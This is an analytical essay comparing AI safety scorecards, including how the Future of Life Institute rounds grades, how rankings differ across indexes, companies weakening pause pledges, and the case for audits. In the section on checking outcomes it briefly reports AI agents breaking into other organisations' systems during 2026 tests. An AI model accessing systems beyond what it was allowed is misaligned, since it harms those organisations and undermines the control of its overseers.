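The institute converts letters into US grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. On this scale a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3 and a C 2.0. The institute appears to round down when it converts averages back into letters. Anthropic received a C+ with 2.66, only 0.04 short of a B-, and OpenAI received a C with 2.28, only 0.02 short of a C+. The report doesn't state this rule, but every overall grade in both editions fits it. The domain grades fit it too. For all nine companies, the average of the six published letters is lower than the overall score, as it would be if the institute had rounded each domain down. The report's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place, but its tables show a C.

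OpenAI's fall from a C+ in December to a C in July reflects a drop of 0.03 points. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer grading OpenAI a full letter higher in one of the six domains would have raised its overall score by 1 / (5 × 6), or 0.033, enough to keep its C+. The institute also added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions. The downgrade is too small to support any conclusion about OpenAI. The gap of almost a full point between OpenAI and Meta is much more reliable, because closing it would take a change of nearly a full letter in every domain.

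### Scoring promises and scoring disclosure

Two other scorecards are narrower. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve frameworks using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, so a company can dispute any single judgement. On the scale, 0% means that a framework doesn't mention the principle and 100% means exemplary practice (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025).

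Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice for every criterion. If one company scores 60% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 50%, both average 35%, but the peer ceiling is 55%. For the real companies it was 54%, three times the median, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying their competitors' practices.

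Copying the best competitor may still not be enough. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an earlier proposal for grading the same documents, suggests that an ideal framework might forbid training the most advanced models until someone can formally verify their safety, a rule that developers could not copy from any of today's frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the 2025 paper explains the method and its limits in detail. The researchers checked whether a framework contains a commitment, and acknowledge that developers' practices may not match their documents.

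The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as where the training data came from and how much energy the training used. The average was just under 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index awards points only for disclosure, so a company could earn a point by describing a reckless practice.

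Five developers appear in all of these scorecards and in AI Lab Watch's. The table ranks the five against each other. SaferAI's row uses its July 2025 ratings.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Transparency index, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

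The scorecards all rank Anthropic first and xAI last, but they disagree on the order of the companies in between. SaferAI gave Meta 22% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%, mainly because it rated Google DeepMind higher for safety research and planning. AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, so readers can check how much they affect the scores. If all seven weights were equal, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would score about 26%, 20% and 15%, and their order would stay the same. Readers can't run this check within the AI Safety Index's domains, because each reviewer chose their own weights.

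The scorecards' agreement on first and last place is weaker evidence than it looks because they share material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence. It also built on AI Lab Watch's list of each developer's safety research. If SaferAI misread a framework, the institute's reviewers could easily have repeated the mistake.

The transparency index is more independent, and it differs most from the AI Safety Index on DeepSeek. It puts DeepSeek in the same middle group as OpenAI and Meta, while the AI Safety Index gives DeepSeek a failing grade overall and a D- for information sharing. The two indexes probably differ because they cover different information. A company can explain in detail how it trained a model and say nothing about incidents or extreme risks.

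### What followed the grades

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing, according to an IEEE Spectrum account quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026, Anthropic had a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C, and Meta had a D+. All four companies' grades had improved, but the indicators and reviewers had also changed, so some of the improvement may come from the grading.

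Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between December 2025 and July 2026. Its score rose by 0.22, with better grades in four domains and a worse one for current harms. It would have reached fourth place even without improving, because the companies that were fourth and fifth in December had both fallen below Meta's old score of 1.10. Reviewers noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle. The reshuffle could explain the better grades, as could Meta's wish to escape the bottom of the table.

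Published whistleblowing policies have also become more common. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published one, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, from the Croatian technology site Bug.hr. A year later, Anthropic had published one too, while Meta and Google DeepMind had either described theirs in the survey or published something close to one. The index may have helped, since 16 of its survey questions are about whistleblowing, but nobody has shown that those questions led Anthropic to publish its policy.

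More companies also published fuller safety frameworks in 2026, but the institute itself points to a cause other than its grades, the approaching deadlines in American and European laws. Nearly every large developer is graded, so there are hardly any ungraded ones under the same laws to compare them with.

Documents written only because a scorer asked for them are the best evidence that a scorecard had an effect. In 2024, the transparency index's researchers stopped relying on public information and asked companies to write transparency reports. Fourteen companies did, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators each. The average score rose from 37 to 58. The companies would hardly have written these reports unprompted, so the index clearly caused most of this disclosure.

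In 2025 the average score fell back to 41, and only seven of the 13 scored companies prepared a report. The researchers had also revised the indicators and added companies, which explains part of the fall. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Some AI companies seem to have lost interest after the first request, as did the Asian firms that stopped responding to emails about their spam.

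Participation in the Future of Life Institute's own survey has held up better. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of its December edition, presented answers from five companies as a first. Five answered again in 2026, although xAI did not. The institute publishes the answers in full, so even readers who disagree with the grades can learn things the companies had not disclosed elsewhere.

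### Weaker pledges and steady grades

A pledge to pause commits a company to stop developing or releasing a model if its dangers outgrow the company's safeguards. It is probably the most important promise in a safety framework, because outsiders can learn from it what the company will do if all its other measures fail. The reviewers found that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges. Anthropic, for instance, had replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Axios reported the retreat under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

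Grades for safety frameworks changed little between the two editions. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C.

This can happen whenever a grade averages many features. Suppose a company's framework is graded on ten equally weighted features. The company improves five of them by one grade point each but drops its pledge to pause, so that feature falls from 3 points to 0. The framework's average still rises by 0.2. In Anthropic's case, reviewers credited the framework's detailed definitions and thresholds and the outside review of the company's risk reports. One also judged that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Since reviewers choose their own weights, the others may have given the pledge less weight or been more impressed by the other features.

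A scorer could prevent this by capping the grade of any framework that lacks a firm pledge to pause. But scorers would have to decide which missing promises justify a cap, and not everyone would choose this one. A company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful competitor, in which case a conditional pledge is more honest and more useful. The reviewers reject this argument because no company would ever have to stop if each waited for the others. Both sides have a point, but the letter grades alone don't show readers that the question is disputed.

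The grades did not prevent the retreat, though it might have gone further without them. A company that ranks first with a C+ both before and after weakening its pledge has also learned that the change will do little to lower its grade in the next edition.

### Does the index reward talking?

Critics can object that the index rewards disclosure more than safety. The 2026 results fit this objection, since the five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. If answering were unrelated to the grade, this ranking would occur by chance once in 126 times.

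Answering the survey directly adds little to a company's score. Participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so with equal weights, going from the worst mark to the best on it would add about 0.07 points to the overall score. The answers probably help more by giving reviewers something to credit. But companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it, which would produce a split between companies that answered and those that didn't even if the answers had no effect on scores.

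The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish between a company that does little and one that discloses little. It also cannot independently verify most of what companies report. In the index's defence, silence is informative when disclosure is easy. A company with a good whistleblowing policy loses nothing by publishing it, so a company that publishes none probably doesn't have a good one. The reviewers also looked for evidence that contradicted the companies' documents. They judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it and had suppressed dissent in other cases.

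This defence doesn't work for information that is dangerous to publish. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their model weights, so the index leaves this out. As a result, developers at opposite ends of RAND's security levels could get the same grade.

### Who sits on the panel

The reviewers may also share a point of view, since they were chosen by the Future of Life Institute, whose mission is to reduce extreme risks. One reviewer, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and the institute quotes him calling the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could have excellent safety practices and disagree with that statement.

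We can partly test how much this affects the ranking by dropping the existential safety domain, which depends most on the reviewers' view of the future and has the lowest grades. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains raises Anthropic to 2.8, which would be a B-, but the first four places and the last three stay in the same order. A panel that cared less about human extinction would probably have given higher grades but ranked the companies in much the same way.

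Dropping a domain can't remove the effect of a view that the reviewers share and that affects their grades in all six domains. A second panel, chosen by a different organisation, could grade the same evidence without seeing the first panel's grades. This would take little extra work, since most of the effort goes into collecting the evidence. The institute could also publish how widely its reviewers disagreed. It now keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means everyone gave a C or half the panel gave a B and the other half a D.

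Chinese companies could raise a related complaint, because several indicators reward voluntary pledges, which are common in the United States, while Chinese developers mostly respond to binding rules and official standards. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain so they can take this into account, but it doesn't tell them how much credit to give for obeying a law.

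### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company in last place, told AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI. It makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection has some force for particular indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, but the maker of an open model has largely given up control over that. It also can't monitor users when the model runs on somebody else's computer.

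Most of the index has nothing to do with openness, however. Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, or test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said his organisation had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting an answer. Z.ai, which also makes open models, answered the survey and scored more than twice as high. Mistral was also near the bottom of the transparency index, on which makers of open models do better than average.

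It is also debatable whether the index should count indicators that don't apply to open models. The lack of a safeguard is still a danger, even if open models can't have it. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs itself when somebody discovers a dangerous use, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Leaving these indicators out would make the index a fairer measure of Mistral's effort but a less useful measure of the risk.

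### No outcome to check against

The index grades nine companies, which is too few to test whether the grades predict later harm. One of its domains concerns disasters that have never happened, and if one did happen, nobody could use it to improve the index.

Smaller incidents are a poor way to check the grades. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest scores. This doesn't show that companies with higher grades are less safe, because both companies build unusually capable agents, and a less open company might not have disclosed such an incident. The index's reviewers did identify a relevant weakness beforehand. They noted that companies rarely examine the risks of using new models internally, and that OpenAI completed its outside testing only after a period of broad internal use.

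Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, discusses news reports linking Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed around 120 people. Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that even such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, but the company still got the best grade for current harms, a B-. The grade combines good benchmark results with a reported role in civilian deaths, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. The scores also don't certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

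As a more modest test, the institute could record each company's promises and check a year later which ones it kept. If companies with a B for their safety frameworks kept no more of their promises than companies with a D, the grades would be measuring little more than how well the frameworks were written. This test wouldn't show whether the promises prevent harm, but the institute wouldn't have to wait for a disaster to run it, and each company makes dozens of promises to check.

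### What an audit could add

An auditor with access to a company's records can check whether it did what it wrote down, which reviewers can't do from public documents alone. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Future of Life Institute singles out the Illinois law because it also requires independent audits.

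Suppose a developer released twelve models or major updates in a year and, for three of them, skipped a safety test that its framework requires. An auditor who checked the records of four randomly chosen releases would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the three. The index's reviewers would have almost no chance, because the text of the framework would be the same whether or not anyone followed it.

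An audit of this kind depends on promises specific enough for an auditor to check whether a company kept them. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor couldn't show that a company had failed to do something it only said it might consider. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, so an auditor often couldn't tell whether a company had exceeded its limit.

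Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer. Grading the frameworks counters the second incentive, since a vaguer document should earn a lower mark. This is a good argument for having both fines and grades, provided that graders notice when a developer drops a promise.

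The auditor's independence also matters. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay the outside specialists who test their models, and that other companies disclose little about whether their testers are free to publish. A tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Having a regulator choose the auditor, or paying the auditor from fees pooled across all developers, would weaken that incentive.

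Outsiders who work inside a company all year could see more than an auditor who visits once. In *AI #197*, a December 2026 edition of a newsletter on AI, thezvi reports that OpenAI has announced it will allow some form of these "embedded evaluators". If they can report freely, a future index could mark each indicator as confirmed by an outsider or claimed only by the company, and give full credit only to confirmed indicators.
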